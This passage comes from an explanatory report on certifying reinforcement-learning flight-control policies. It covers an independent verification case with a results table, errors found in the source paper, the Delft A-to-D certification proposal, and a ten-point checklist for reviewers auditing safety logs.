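**4. Model learning.** The developers choose the reward, train the policy and run their own tests. They initially trained the vehicle's policy for 500 simulated missions using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an actor-critic algorithm.

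**5. Verification.** The independent team runs tests the developers have never seen. In this case, it ran 500 random missions and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further runs and checked the requirements on that model.

In stage 6, deployment, the team tests the policy inside the complete system and logs faulty behaviour as sequences of states and actions, because a single command seldom explains a failure. This stage is only planned for the vehicle, because the policy did not pass stage 5.

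| Measure | Required | Developers' tests | Random tests | Starts near obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met every requirement in the general tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3, but they do not report retraining the vehicle. For the jet, an equivalent test would have a separate team start recoveries in nose-low stalls without telling the developers which stalls it used.

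The results in the table are less conclusive than they appear. The developers' 60.2% success rate over 1,000 missions doesn't establish the required 60%, because at 95% confidence it supports a rate of only about 57.6%. The failure near the obstacle isn't certain either, since a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do that badly in 250 missions about a quarter of the time. The requirement for unsafe zones limits each mission, but the test results are averaged, and an average of 15.94 steps could include many missions above 20.

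The paper also has mistakes that matter in a safety argument. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative penalty, so hitting the obstacle would earn the vehicle 10 points. The formulas for the mathematical model swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the software used the correct reward and formulas, but a regulator who received only the document could not tell whether it did.

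### The Delft proposal

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) is a research proposal from Delft University of Technology that no regulator has adopted. It sorts applications into levels A to D by the worst consequence of a failure and by how much authority the policy has. The letters resemble those of development assurance levels, but the scheme is separate. Under the proposal, an application must meet the requirements of its own level and all lower ones.

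| Level | Worst consequence | Hazard modelling | After a change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | Declare that the policy is robust and that tests covered a fair number of cases | Declare that the change harms no existing function |
| C | Major | Test robustness across the expected range of operation | Repeat extensive robustness tests |
| B | Hazardous | Add safeguards against rare events | Certify again after retraining; certify added training separately if existing behaviour stays the same |
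| A | Catastrophic | Test all ranges of operation and the worst cases; add safeguards that predict hazards and detect untested states or actions | Certify again after any change |

Applicants must also state how well they understand each potential hazard, its effects and its probability, and they must simulate rare events before deployment. Ribeiro and colleagues also want the files behind the policy, which may include the actor, the critics and the replay buffer. For the jet, the buffer would help a reviewer check whether the last part of training included stalls.

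The jet would be at level A, where several requirements are hard to apply. For algorithms such as SAC, the proposal restricts the policy to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has tested. The jet's measurements vary continuously, so it will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, and the team would have to define how close two states must be to count as the same.

Level A also forbids a policy from passing through a temporarily bad state on the way to a good one. But an aircraft usually loses height before it recovers from a stall, and Demir and colleagues' policy banks past 90 degrees on its way to level flight. The applicant would have to define "bad" for every phase of the recovery to establish whether the rule prohibits either manoeuvre. Terms such as "a fair number of cases" also need figures so that reviewers can apply them consistently.

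The rule on changes follows the same logic as reopening log entries after retraining, but it could discourage improvements. If the jet's team found a small elevator oscillation after certification, correcting it would mean repeating the whole process, so the team might leave it and warn pilots instead. A shorter process for small changes would require evidence that the policy still behaves as before everywhere else, and tests can provide this only for the states they include.

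### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer cannot repeat years of analysis, but can test whether a submitted log is reliable by following selected entries to the original files.

1. **Trace entries both ways.** Choose a failed run at random from the raw simulator files and find its log entry. Then choose a closed entry and find the runs that justified closing it. A failed run without an entry suggests that the team left out results.
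2. **Repeat one result.** With the policy's checksum, the simulator version and the starting state, one simulated recovery should come out the same again. If it doesn't, the log is missing part of the configuration.
3. **Compare old and new severity ratings.** Changing a rating from catastrophic to hazardous permits 100 times as many failures and lowers the development assurance level. The log should link the change to a new safeguard or trial, not just to new wording.
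4. **Read the code for the reward and the pass criteria.** The description in the report may contain a wrong sign or omit a penalty.
5. **Look for averages in place of limits.** If a requirement applies to every recovery, the evidence should give the worst result and the number of violations.
6. **Count every attempt.** The 3,000 successful recoveries mean less if the team tested nine earlier policies in the same way and discarded them.
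7. **Question every multiplication of probabilities.** For FC-3, the reviewer should look for anything that could both cause the upset and defeat the recovery, such as ice or a false bank reading.
8. **Find the trial behind each assumption about the crew.** If the log relies on pilots taking over within three seconds, the trial should include the alarms and false displays that the fault would produce.
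9. **Check the scope of each standard cited.** The first issue of ED-324 will not cover a level A policy trained by reinforcement learning, even if the team meets all its objectives.
10. **List the known failures that remain.** For each one, the log should name what keeps the aircraft out of those conditions or takes over from the policy, and who accepted the remaining risk.
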